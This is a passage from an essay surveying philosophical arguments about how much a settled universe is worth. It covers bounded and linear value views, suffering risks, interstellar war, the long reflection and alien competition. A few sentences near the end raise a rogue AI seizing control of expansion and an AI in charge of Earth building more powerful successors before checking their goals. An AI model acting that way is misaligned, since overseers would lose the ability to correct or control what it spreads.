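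To make "half" exact, they turn the gambles that define "twice as good" into a scale, with extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. A best feasible future is one as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. The value of any other future is the probability p at which you would be indifferent between two options:

- that future for certain
- a best feasible future with probability p, and extinction otherwise.

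If you would give up common-sense utopia only for a more than 80% chance of the best feasible future, then common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8 for you. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if its value is above 0.9 and mostly-great if it is above 0.5.

This definition combines how much good a future contains with how willing a person is to take risks. Someone might think that a well-settled universe contains a billion times as much good as common-sense utopia and still refuse to bet on it, because she can't bear the risk of extinction. Common-sense utopia would then have a value close to 1 for her, even though she would still want the extra galaxies if she could have them safely.

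Linear views do badly on the test. Common-sense utopia uses at most one of the roughly 10²² stars within reach, so on a linear view it has at most about 10⁻²² of the value of a near-best future. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, has about 10⁻⁵ of that value, which makes it some 10¹⁷ times better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Most people would find that absurd. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, adds that someone could hold a linear view and also a rule against taking such gambles. They would then choose common-sense utopia in practice, but would still have to say that the gamble was far better.

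Moorhouse and MacAskill share the intuition that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the future could be, but they come to distrust that intuition, partly because people adapt. We tend to think our lives would be almost perfect if we had some particular thing, then we get it and notice how much better life could be. The same might happen to people who reached a future that now looks ideal. But this is weak evidence for a linear view, because wanting another pay rise soon after getting one doesn't show that the first was worth only a billionth of what is possible.

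### Fanaticism

The total view is fanatical, because it implies that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any guaranteed outcome. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same property recklessness. In their story, a devil offers a dying person a series of life extensions, each longer but slightly less certain than the last. Forethought used the same chain of gambles to defend the Saturation View.

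Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. You can be reckless and accept the whole series. You can be timid, meaning that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight drop in its probability. Or you can deny that "better than" is transitive. If you rank gambles by their expected value, you are reckless exactly when value has no upper limit, and timid otherwise.

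A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities could lead you to ignore everything, because almost any outcome is very unlikely if you describe it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which uses the best and worst extremes of a gamble only to break ties, but it still needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.001%, a 0.0011% chance of a big enough prize can still beat common-sense utopia, so the rule hardly helps. It also implies that creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

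Recklessness and timidity both have worse consequences than they first seem to. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that nobody can produce an infinite amount of good, and must divide their resources between a finite utopia and research into infinite value. If they are reckless, they prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite amount, so they spend nearly everything on the research. They continue even as it keeps failing, because they never become completely certain that it is hopeless. MacAskill notes that the search would have steeply diminishing returns, since people would try the most likely methods first. So a total utilitarian who took infinite value seriously might have less use for the billionth galaxy than her theory suggests.

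To see the problem with timidity, suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% chance that it fails and saves only 999. She then offers 100,000, with the same 1% chance of failure, but only 998 saved if it fails. Each offer seems an obvious improvement on the one before. After a thousand such offers, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody when it fails. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000.

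These numbers are far beyond what the reachable universe could provide. A defender of modest human values could say that she has no opinion about 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and needs to rank only the futures that could happen. This answers some of the stranger cases, but a civilisation choosing between one star and 10²² stars still has to decide where along that range extra resources stop mattering much.

### A limit on the value of the whole universe

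The most natural bounded view limits the total value of everything that exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this limit would make little practical difference to us. If there are vast numbers of civilisations beyond our reach, our contribution would move the total only a short way along the curve relating resources to value. A short piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, so the value we add would grow almost in proportion to the resources we use.

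For example, if one unit is the amount of good in common-sense utopia, the value of a universe with x units of good might be x/(1 + x), which never exceeds 1.

| Good that exists elsewhere | Value we add with 1 unit | Value we add with 10 units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.909 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 units | 0.000000997 | 0.00000988 | 9.9 |
| 1% chance of none, otherwise 1,000 units | 0.00500 | 0.00910 | 1.8 |

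On the bounded view, if we are alone, creating ten times as much good is less than twice as valuable. If there are 1,000 units of good elsewhere, it is almost ten times as valuable, so the bounded view behaves like a linear one. Tarsney and Thomas reach a similar result for the average view.

A defender of modest values can use the last row to make a good reply. Nobody knows whether other civilisations exist, but what we do matters about half a million times more if they don't. The case where we are alone therefore dominates the expected value, even if its probability is only 1%. She should act almost exactly as if we were alone, and in that case a good solar system achieves most of the value possible by her standards.

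This reply has a problem, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with another story. Historians in a happy society report that the past was happy too, but they can't rule out a conspiracy theory on which it was horrible. On a bounded view, an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true can be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false, because a universe with a good past is already close to the limit of value. It seems wrong for an unlikely theory about the distant past to have so much influence over whom we help now. Someone who settles for one solar system because of the 1% chance that we are alone reasons the same way, even if she finds the conclusion more appealing.

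### A limit on what humanity adds

She could avoid all this by applying the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. Civilisations beyond our reach would then not affect how much our own achievements are worth. But Greaves argues in *On the desire to make a difference* that this way of thinking can lead us away from what would be better overall. It seems harmless because we can't control what happens on the other side of the world, so we may as well concentrate on what we can change.

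The next table shows how. In this example, the rest of the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain 10 units of good, and we can't affect which.

| Option | If the rest is empty | If the rest contains 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| A | We add 5, for a total of 5 | We add 5, for a total of 15 |
| B | We add 16, for a total of 16 | We add nothing, for a total of 10 |

Suppose we value only our own contribution, and that adding x units is worth x/(1 + x). Option A is then worth 0.83 and option B only 0.47, so A is better by this measure. But A gives the universe an even chance of 5 or 15 units, while B gives it an even chance of 10 or 16. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some, so in decision theorists' terms B stochastically dominates A. Preferring A therefore means preferring a worse lottery for the universe as a whole.

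That objection is serious for anyone who wants to make the universe as good as possible, but much weaker against someone who wants her own civilisation to go well. A parent saving for her daughter's schooling doesn't first ask how children in other countries are likely to do, and we don't usually think her irrational. If human values are partial in this way even after reflection, a limit on the value of humanity's contribution may describe them better than a limit on the value of the whole universe. The objection keeps its full force if reflection would make us impartial.

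The limit also need not be so low that one solar system nearly reaches it. If a perfect galaxy were worth 0.5 on the same kind of curve, nine galaxies would be worth 0.9 and 99 would be worth 0.99. Common-sense utopia would then fail the test almost as badly as it does on a linear view, but a civilisation would still have very little reason to want the other 20 billion galaxies.

### Adding up the good and the bad

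Any bounded view also needs a way to deal with suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good, then applies the curve to the result. Separate aggregation applies the curve to the good and the bad separately, then subtracts. Suppose we can have either 10 units of good with 1 unit of bad, or 5 units of good and nothing bad. Under joint aggregation the first option is better, because 9 net units are worth more than 5. Under separate aggregation the second can be better, if the curve flattens enough that the extra 5 units of good add less value than the 1 unit of bad takes away.

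| Method | 10 good and 1 bad | 5 good and 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural, but under it a tiny proportion of bad can stop a future from being mostly-great. Suppose that the upper limit on value is 1, that common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.5, and that the scale for bad things mirrors the scale for good ones. A civilisation then fills all 10²² star systems and makes one part in 10²² of what it does bad instead of good. That is a whole star system of bad, worth −0.5 or less. Even if the good is almost at its limit, the total can't be above 0.5, so the future isn't mostly-great. One part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, would be a tiny fraction of a cent.

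They call such a view fussy because very few futures come close to the best on it. They also call linear views fussy, which is confusing here because only a linear view's fussiness is a reason to use more resources. Separate aggregation can even favour a smaller civilisation, as can the variable-value views that count every bad life in full. In the next table, each star system produces one unit in total, and one millionth of what a civilisation produces is bad. The last column keeps the limit on good but lets the bad add up without limit.

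| Star systems settled | Joint | Separate | Separate, with no limit on the bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.001 | −999 |

On both separate versions, the best size is about 1,000 systems. The best size is generally about one divided by the square root of the bad share, so if the bad share were one part in 10²², it would be about 10¹¹ systems, or roughly one large galaxy. A defender of modest values may be happy with this result, since it isn't obviously a defect to be unable to ignore a star system full of torment, however many good lives exist elsewhere.

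Her view, like the Saturation View, has difficulty with very bad worlds. If there is a limit to how bad suffering can be, further suffering counts for too little, but without one a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. If the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, any chance of it above about 1 in 10,000 makes extinction better than a gamble between the two. MacAskill mentions one exception, that extinction might be worse if aliens would settle our region instead and were more likely to make it terrible.

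Small amounts of bad matter much less under joint aggregation, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it probably makes common-sense utopia mostly-great. They object that it makes the balance between good and bad matter too much. If a million galaxies of bad things were exactly cancelled out by galaxies of good things, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly-great. Adding a star system of equally intense misery instead would make the future as bad as the utopia would have made it good.

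A defender could reply that, in practice, good and bad on the scale of a million galaxies won't cancel out to within one star system. This is true, but it doesn't explain the judgement itself, and most people would say that a universe with a million galaxies of misery was dreadful whatever happened around one more star. The case makes joint aggregation hard to believe as a complete theory, but it is a weaker objection to using joint aggregation only for futures that are overwhelmingly good.

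In the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes somebody with modest values, who needs only her own part of the universe to be the way she wants and the rest to be free of things she finds morally repugnant. He thinks this view is coherent and not totally doomed, though less tenable than it may seem. He also warns against thinking that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value must be barren. Its joy and freedom would be real, and could far exceed those in all of history so far.

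### When nobody knows which view is right

If every view has serious problems, it would be rash to be certain of any of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to three views. The first is linear in both good and bad, the second limits both, and the third limits only good.

| Future | Linear | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
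| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The obvious way to combine the views is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then has a value of

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53.

It is therefore as good as a gamble with a 53% chance (the essay gives 54%) of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The linear view's figure is generous, but replacing it with 10⁻²² would barely change the average.

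This calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. The views themselves don't determine whether it does. Multiplying all the numbers in one view's column by ten doesn't change that view's ranking of gambles, but it gives the view ten times as much weight in the average.

To see how much the choice of scale matters, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two strategies. The safer one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The riskier one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table below shows the expected value of each strategy, calculated from the figures above by treating a near-best future as the best feasible one and dystopia as the worst. Extinction always has a value of zero, and only numbers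 in the same row are comparable.

| What the views agree about | Safer strategy | Riskier strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The gap between the worst future and the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairs of views, compared in turn | 167 | 1,667 |

The riskier strategy is far worse than extinction in the first row but the better choice in the other three, even though the moral beliefs and estimates of the risks are the same in all four.

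Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because those methods depend on how much of the universe we can reach. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. The first method would have required anyone who learned this to cut the linear view's influence over ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been. It would be strange for a view on which size matters so much to lose nearly all its influence because the universe turned out to be larger than people had thought.

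The last method links the scales by finding something that plausibly has the same value on two views. Each additional unit of suffering counts in full on both the linear view and the view with a limit only on good, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. Good futures have the same value on the two bounded views. Linking the scales this way makes the best future worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on the others, so the linear view dominates whenever large amounts of good are at stake.

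Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend scaling the views so that their values have equal variance across possible outcomes. They think this comes closest to giving every view an equal say. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that this method makes the safer of the two strategies slightly better. They tentatively conclude that on the most plausible methods the linear view should have more influence than the bounded ones over choices between good futures. MacAskill also mentions a reason to give the linear view less influence. Before knowing what the world was like, a supporter of this view would have wanted most of her influence in possible worlds where people could create far more value than they can in ours. If she gets that, she should have little influence in our world.

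Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that uncertainty favours recklessness. Suppose you treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, and always prefer an option that is better on some view you take seriously and worse on none. Your overall preferences must then be a weighted sum of those views. If even one view has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so even slight credence in a reckless view makes you reckless.

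This result concerns prizes of unlimited size, so it doesn't by itself rule out modest values for people who are uncertain of them. For a civilisation with 10²² stars, the answer depends on how much weight the linear view gets, which the argument doesn't settle. With the weights used in the first average, common-sense utopia is still better than an even chance of the best feasible future. Some philosophers reject averaging altogether and say that you should follow the moral theory you find most likely. That prevents theories with small credences from dominating the decision, but it gives no advice to someone split equally between three theories.

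Uncertainty matters less for a civilisation that already has common-sense utopia and is deciding whether to use the remaining stars. All three views rank the best feasible future above common-sense utopia, so the choice of scale matters only if expansion might go wrong. If the only alternative to the best feasible future is the worst, the first method favours expansion only when the chance of the worst is below about 1 in 7,000. Comparing the views in pairs favours expansion at any risk up to about 1 in 3.

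## Reasons to wait or to leave the universe unused

Whether a civilisation should risk a good society for a much larger one depends on how likely expansion is to go wrong, and how badly. Some writers think the danger is so great that we should never settle other star systems. Others would allow settlement only under certain conditions, or only after a long pause. The same worry, for example that settlers will create vast suffering, might lead someone to oppose expansion outright, accept it once a reliable safeguard exists, or want to wait until people understand the risk better.

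### How settlement could increase suffering

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a probability of about 70% that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Settlers might spread life to other planets, including wild animals, most of which die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might run simulations so detailed that the creatures in them feel pain. Large AI systems might contain simple learning programs that suffer, and whoever profited from them would have little reason to check whether they did. Tomasik also thinks the largest source of suffering could easily be something nobody has thought of.

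Settlement could also prevent some suffering. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help wild animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that nobody has found any such animals, and that many people would rather leave alien habitats alone. Even if every reachable planet had suffering animals and settlers were determined to help them, he would still expect total suffering to rise. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that used the rest could run vastly more minds. Unless hardly any of those minds suffered, they would add more suffering than the rescues prevented.

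This argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that settlement would be bad. A country that grows from one million people to a hundred million will have more toothache and grief, but few people think that makes it worse. Gottlieb (2023) says in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that settlement counts as a suffering catastrophe only if it makes lives on the whole vastly worse than they would otherwise have been.

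Other writers define a suffering risk, or s-risk, more broadly as a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, whatever else the future contains. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) names space colonisation as a major example. By this definition, creating 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones would be a suffering catastrophe, even though only one being in ten billion would be unhappy.

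Tomasik's guess of 70% does not count happiness. But he guessed there was a slightly less than 50% chance that a settled universe would contain more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them.

### How much weight suffering should get

Gottlieb borrows a way of comparing the two from the researcher David Althaus. Let e be the number of units of happiness we expect for each unit of suffering, and n the number it takes to make up for one. The value of the future is then

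suffering × (e − n).

If e is 100, someone whose n is 3 will count a net gain of 97 for each unit of suffering, while someone whose n is 1,000 will count a net loss of 900. Settling more galaxies multiplies the total without changing its sign, so their disagreement grows with the civilisation.

Althaus suggests finding your own n by imagining a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, then asking how many people the utopia would need before you were willing to create that world. Someone who wanted a hundred happy people for each unhappy one, as in one of the surveys described earlier, would easily approve of a future with one unhappy being in ten billion.

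Only a stricter view would reject that future. Negative utilitarians give suffering priority over happiness, and some think that only suffering counts, or that no amount of happiness can make up for enough suffering. On these views, settling 10²² stars would almost certainly be wrong, since some extreme suffering would occur somewhere. But extreme suffering also occurs on Earth, so the same views imply that it would be better if everyone here died painlessly. Most people regard that as a reason to reject these views.

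In Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik compares space settlement to Ursula Le Guin's story about a happy city that depends on the misery of one child. He thinks the comparison makes settlement look better than it would be, because he expects far more suffering for each unit of happiness than in the story. But the comparison is unfair to settlement in one respect. Much of the suffering in a settled universe might, unlike the child's, benefit nobody, and a civilisation could then prevent it without giving up anything it wanted.

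Gottlieb is hopeful for a similar reason. He thinks much suffering is a by-product of getting something else cheaply, as on factory farms, so better technology will let people get what they want without the suffering. Raising cattle in a space colony would be impractical, which is another reason to develop lab-grown meat. The argument works where a painless substitute is cheaper. It is less reassuring about digital minds, because a program that suffers might be the cheapest way to do a job, and its owner might never find out that it suffers.

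### An attempt to add up the arguments

One essayist has tried to list every consideration that bears on the expected value of human expansion, many of which come in opposing pairs. The essayist accepts the total view and gives a unit of suffering no more weight than a unit of happiness, so the result doesn't depend on a suffering-focused morality.

| Subject | Reason for optimism | Reason for pessimism |
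|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have harmed one another and animals on a huge scale |
| Intentions | People mostly want good things, and technology helps them get them | Some people want power, revenge or cruelty |
| Evolution | It can favour altruists who plan for the future | It tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Power | Beings who can suffer may be able to protect themselves | The most numerous beings may be digital minds without any power |
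| Bargaining | Cooperation benefits everyone who takes part | Threats to cause suffering can extort resources |

The essayist gave each consideration a score and tried different ways of combining the scores, including other people's. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. The essayist concludes that the expected value of expansion is not highly positive, and that people who care about the distant future should spend less on preventing extinction and more on making the future good.

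Those percentages show how often various ways of adding up subjective scores gave each result, not how likely the future is to be good or bad, and the essayist warns readers not to trust them far. Adding up scores is also a poor way to estimate an average that a few extreme cases may dominate. A 1% chance of a future a million times better than any of the others was bad would make the expected value highly positive, no matter how many items on the list pointed the other way. Tomasik has suggested that a few unlikely but extreme scenarios may determine whether the expected value is positive, and that the very good ones are plausibly more likely than the very bad ones.

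The list is more persuasive as a reason to doubt that expansion is obviously good. It doesn't support staying on Earth for ever. The essayist's own motto is that we must make sure the future we would build is worth living in before humanity colonises the universe.

### War between settlements

Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, opposes settlement mainly because of war. In an essay for Nautilus, Torres assumes that there are no other advanced civilisations and argues roughly as follows.

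1. People on different worlds will grow apart, partly through natural selection but mostly by altering their own bodies and brains. Their cultures and languages will diverge too.
2. Beings so different from one another will lack trust. Each group will build defences, and its neighbours will suspect that it is preparing to attack.
3. On Earth, a government with a monopoly on force can end a standoff like this. No government could do it across light years, because help would come far too late.
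4. Threats of retaliation won't keep the peace either. With billions of species about, a victim often couldn't tell who had struck, and some weapons might leave nobody to strike back.
5. Striking first will therefore often be rational, even for a civilisation that wants peace.

John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), reports that Torres considers every second of delay in colonising space desirable, and longer delays better. Danaher objects that Torres's argument shows only that we can't rule out a catastrophic war. He thinks distance makes such a war less likely, because two settlements 200 light years apart don't compete for the same resources, and neither has much reason to care what the other is doing.

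Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and concluded that a government can't hold together if messages take more than about three months to arrive. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so Torres seems right that no single government could rule even two star systems. But Kohler also puts the longest practical journey for an army at about six months, so if distance makes policing impossible, it will also prevent most invasions.

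Distance might not protect settlements from every weapon. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting over 3,000 suns entirely into energy. It would also take at least tens of millions of years, which would leave plenty of time to prepare. Vacuum decay would be worse, because a bubble of altered physics would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether this is physically possible. If it is, distance offers almost no protection, and every new settlement adds people who might set it off.

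Ćirković also argues that aggression is a legacy of natural selection, which our digital descendants would leave behind. But later in the same reply, he says that a civilisation devoted to making spaceships would quickly defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe in its place. This would be natural selection among civilisations, which could easily favour aggression.

Frequent wars alone wouldn't make settlement a mistake on the total view. If wars destroyed half of all settlements, the other half would still contain far more good lives than one solar system could. Never expanding would be better only if nearly every settlement perished early or the survivors' lives were bad, perhaps because they lived in constant dread of attack, as Torres fears.

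Torres would reply that we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. But maximin ignores probabilities, so it would forbid having children because some children have dreadful lives. Staying on Earth also has a terrible worst case, since people crowded onto one planet can fight a war that leaves the survivors in misery.

### Whether empty worlds have value of their own

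Some objections to settlement don't depend on anyone suffering. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has written that microbes have intrinsic worth at least equal to that of any other species. If he is right and we found bacteria on Mars, we would have a strong reason to leave them alone.

Gottlieb replies that a thing must have some property that gives it worth. For creatures with wellbeing, that property is consciousness, which microbes almost certainly lack. We care about the bacteria in our gut because they help us digest food, and he sees no moral difference between them and bacteria on Mars.

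A defender of microbes can also argue that Martian bacteria might have arisen independently of life on Earth, which would make them unlike anything else we know. Gottlieb accepts that this could be a reason to study them before building anything, but he thinks the reason would fade once scientists had learned all they could. Someone who values the bacteria as she might value an ancient language will disagree, since she wouldn't want the language to disappear just because linguists had finished recording it.

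Most of the reachable universe probably has no life, so lifeless worlds are the more important case. Gottlieb doubts that a sterile world could have rights. Yet he thinks it would be grotesque to build a roller coaster around Olympus Mons, the giant volcano on Mars, or to fill the floor of the Grand Canyon with a shopping mall. He says such projects would show a failure of "environmental virtue" in the builders, and that settlement doesn't require anything of the kind.

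A familiar test in environmental philosophy is to imagine the last person alive destroying something beautiful for fun. Many people feel that this would be wrong, although nobody is left to miss it. That feeling counts against the reply that barren rock matters to no one. But people may be reacting to the person's contempt rather than to the loss itself, and turning a dead planet into homes for a million people need not show contempt. Anyone who wants to prevent such a settlement has to say that the planet's own value outweighs the good in a million lives.

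Even someone who thinks so about certain worlds could accept a compromise. Setting aside one galaxy in a thousand would preserve about 20 million of them and give up only 0.1% of the achievable value on a linear view. That would be enough for anyone who values wild places in general. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks each world has a right to be left alone, because sparing one doesn't make up for violating another's right. But few people think rock on Earth has such a right, since we quarry hills to build houses.

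### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill recommend delaying expansion rather than rejecting it. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that humanity should first make the risk of destroying itself low and keep it low. It should then work out what it wants, a phase he calls the long reflection, and only after that try to achieve its potential. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* uses an Oxford research agenda's definition of this phase as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value. A passage quoted in Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) gives other proposed lengths, from centuries to millions of years.

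The main reason to reflect before leaving the solar system is that leaving may be hard to undo. Past societies approved of slavery, and ours may be making equally serious mistakes. On Earth, later generations can correct such mistakes. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how people first divide them could shape the future for a very long time. He also expects advanced AI to make it possible to keep a commitment indefinitely. If a probe leaves at nearly the speed of light with an AI whose goals can't change, nobody who later has second thoughts can catch it. This is called value lock-in.

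The fear of lock-in doesn't fit easily with Torres's prediction that settlements will drift apart. If machines copy their goals perfectly, the first settlers' values will last and later settlements will share them. If goals change with each new settlement, the first settlers will have much less influence over later ones than they think. Both possibilities are reasons to think before launching, in the first case to choose good values and in the second to agree on rules for dealing with people who will have different ones.

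As modest first steps, MacAskill suggests that new space laws could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system, or allow such travel only for science. The laws could also expire unless governments renewed them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, and the countries that founded the satellite network Intelsat began with interim agreements, which lasted nine years.

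On the total view, the galaxies lost during a pause hardly matter, because only about one in 5 billion becomes unreachable each year. The chance that civilisation ends during the pause matters more. The last column below uses a chance of one in a million per year.

| Length of pause | Galaxies lost | Chance of extinction during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1% |
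| 1 million years | 0.02% | 63% |

At that level of risk, a million years of reflection would be far too long, and 10,000 years would be justified only if it raised the chance of settling the universe well from 50% to about 50.5%. A very long reflection therefore makes sense only if civilisation is already extremely safe, which is why Ord's order of phases matters. Ćirković says experts have traditionally put the risk from asteroids alone at about one in 100 million per year, which would add up to 1% over a million years. People could guard against that by living in several parts of the solar system, without settling any other star system.

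### Objections to a long pause

Hanson calls the long reflection a spectacularly bad idea. Such a pause would be hard to enforce. If the part of a probe that arrives weighs only 30 grams, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a single group with a launcher could end the pause for everyone. Stopping every such group would require closely monitoring heavy industry throughout the solar system for centuries. The people doing the monitoring might not want to give up their power when the pause ended, and could then cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

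Another worry is stagnation. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* objects that the plan lets societies compete for migrants but gives no credit for economic growth or military strength, and that a ban on settlement must eventually limit resources. An economy that used as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and grew by 2% a year, would not need the sun's entire output for about 1,100 years. Going to other stars wouldn't keep up that growth for long after that, because the number of stars within reach grows only as the cube of travel time, while the economy doubles every 35 years. Still, a reflection lasting tens of thousands of years would have to go without sustained growth in energy use for most of that time.

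Reflection might also fail to produce agreement. Carlsmith doubts that humans would end up with the same values however long they thought, and a long pause would also give manipulators more time to influence people. A pause could still be useful without agreement, because people might discover that some popular goals rest on factual mistakes, such as mistakes about which machines are conscious, and they would learn which disagreements they had to bargain over.

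The essayist who listed the arguments about expansion has another reason to be sceptical of waiting. Pessimists doubt that our descendants will decide well, but the common argument that survival keeps our options open relies on them to reject settlement if it looks harmful. Tomasik agrees, and expects most people who discovered a vast new source of computing power to use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

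If a pause delayed medical progress, many people alive at the time would die before seeing the benefits, and anyone who counts only existing people would then want a much shorter pause. A ban on leaving the solar system needn't cause such a delay, since the sun's output, shared equally among ten billion people, would give each of them a fifth as much energy as the whole Earth now receives in sunlight. However, MacAskill also wants to delay the race for resources inside the solar system, because one country or company could use them to outgrow all the others. That would be harder on existing people, although a rule for sharing those resources could prevent the same danger with less harm to them.

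### If others would take the same galaxies

So far we have assumed that a galaxy humans leave alone will stay empty. Ćirković criticises Torres for ignoring the possibility of extraterrestrial life, and Hanson coined the term "grabby aliens" for civilisations that would spread quickly and take whatever they reached. If such civilisations exist, leaving a galaxy alone may just mean letting one of them take it.

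Suppose our use of a galaxy would be worth U, theirs would be worth T, and P is the probability that they would take it if we didn't. The gain from taking it ourselves is then

U − P × T.

| Our use | Their use | Chance they would take it | Gain from our taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 90% | −0.08 |
| 1 | −1 | 90% | 1.9 |

If aliens would do nearly as much good as we would, most of the case for our expansion disappears. If they would do more good, we may have reason to let them expand instead. If they would fill the galaxy with misery, the case for our expansion becomes almost twice as strong.

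Even someone who expects space settlement to bring only suffering can have a reason to support it, if aliens might otherwise settle the same space and cause more. Tomasik supposes that a galaxy settled by humans would be worth −0.5 and one settled by random aliens −1, with an empty galaxy worth 0. Human settlement is then better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But humans might lose control of their expansion to a rogue AI, or to competition that rewards ruthlessness. If there is a 50% chance of that and the result would be as bad as alien settlement, the threshold rises to 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens are coming.

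He isn't sure that humans would be better settlers than aliens. We seem more compassionate than most animals, but we judge compassion by the standards we grew up with. Humans would also be more likely than aliens to create minds like ours, which could suffer in ways we recognise.

Rivals also increase the loss from waiting, though perhaps not by much. If civilisations a billion light years away in every direction set out when we do, at nearly the speed of light, we would meet them after 500 million light years, ignoring the expansion of space. Each year of delay would bring the meeting point half a light year closer to home and shrink our region by about three parts in a billion. That is 15 times the loss without rivals, but a delay of a million years would still shrink our region by only 0.3%.

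The indirect effects could be worse. Tomasik mentions a suggestion by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld that competition from aliens might push an AI in charge of Earth to build more powerful successors before it could check that they shared its goals. Fear of aliens could therefore cut short the reflection expected to make our settlements better than theirs.

### A guard on every probe

Despite his pessimism, Tomasik doesn't recommend trying to stop space settlement. He thinks somebody will settle space anyway, and that people who want to reduce suffering would do better to drop their opposition in return for safeguards. If opposition had a 1% chance of preventing settlement altogether, for example, a reliable deal that removed 10% of the expected suffering would prevent ten times as much suffering on average.

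Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a safeguard that might form part of such a deal. Nozick used the term "nightwatchman state" for a government that protects people from force and enforces contracts but does little else. Under the proposal, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI with a similarly narrow job. The AI would stay more powerful than anyone in the new settlement and prevent any further probe from leaving without a copy of it.

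The AI would enforce a few rules. Settlers couldn't seize others' resources, waste resources in a race to claim territory, do anything that might destroy the universe, or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise they could live as they liked. If a legitimate authority changed the rules, or somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman would receive an update.

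The guard has to travel with the settlers because punishment from a distance would come too late. News of a crime might take millions of years to reach the nearest galaxy, and the neighbours might prefer not to get involved. Even if each star system had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of going rogue, about ten billion out of 10²² systems would do so. Forethought therefore asks for perfect reliability, which nobody can achieve today, and hopes that error correction and formally verified software will make it possible.

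The proposal would itself be a form of lock-in. Rules that were too strict or too hard to change could block moral progress for billions of years, but if they were too easy to change, someone might rewrite them for bad ends. Forethought wants people to settle the rules only after careful reflection, so adopting them may also require a pause.

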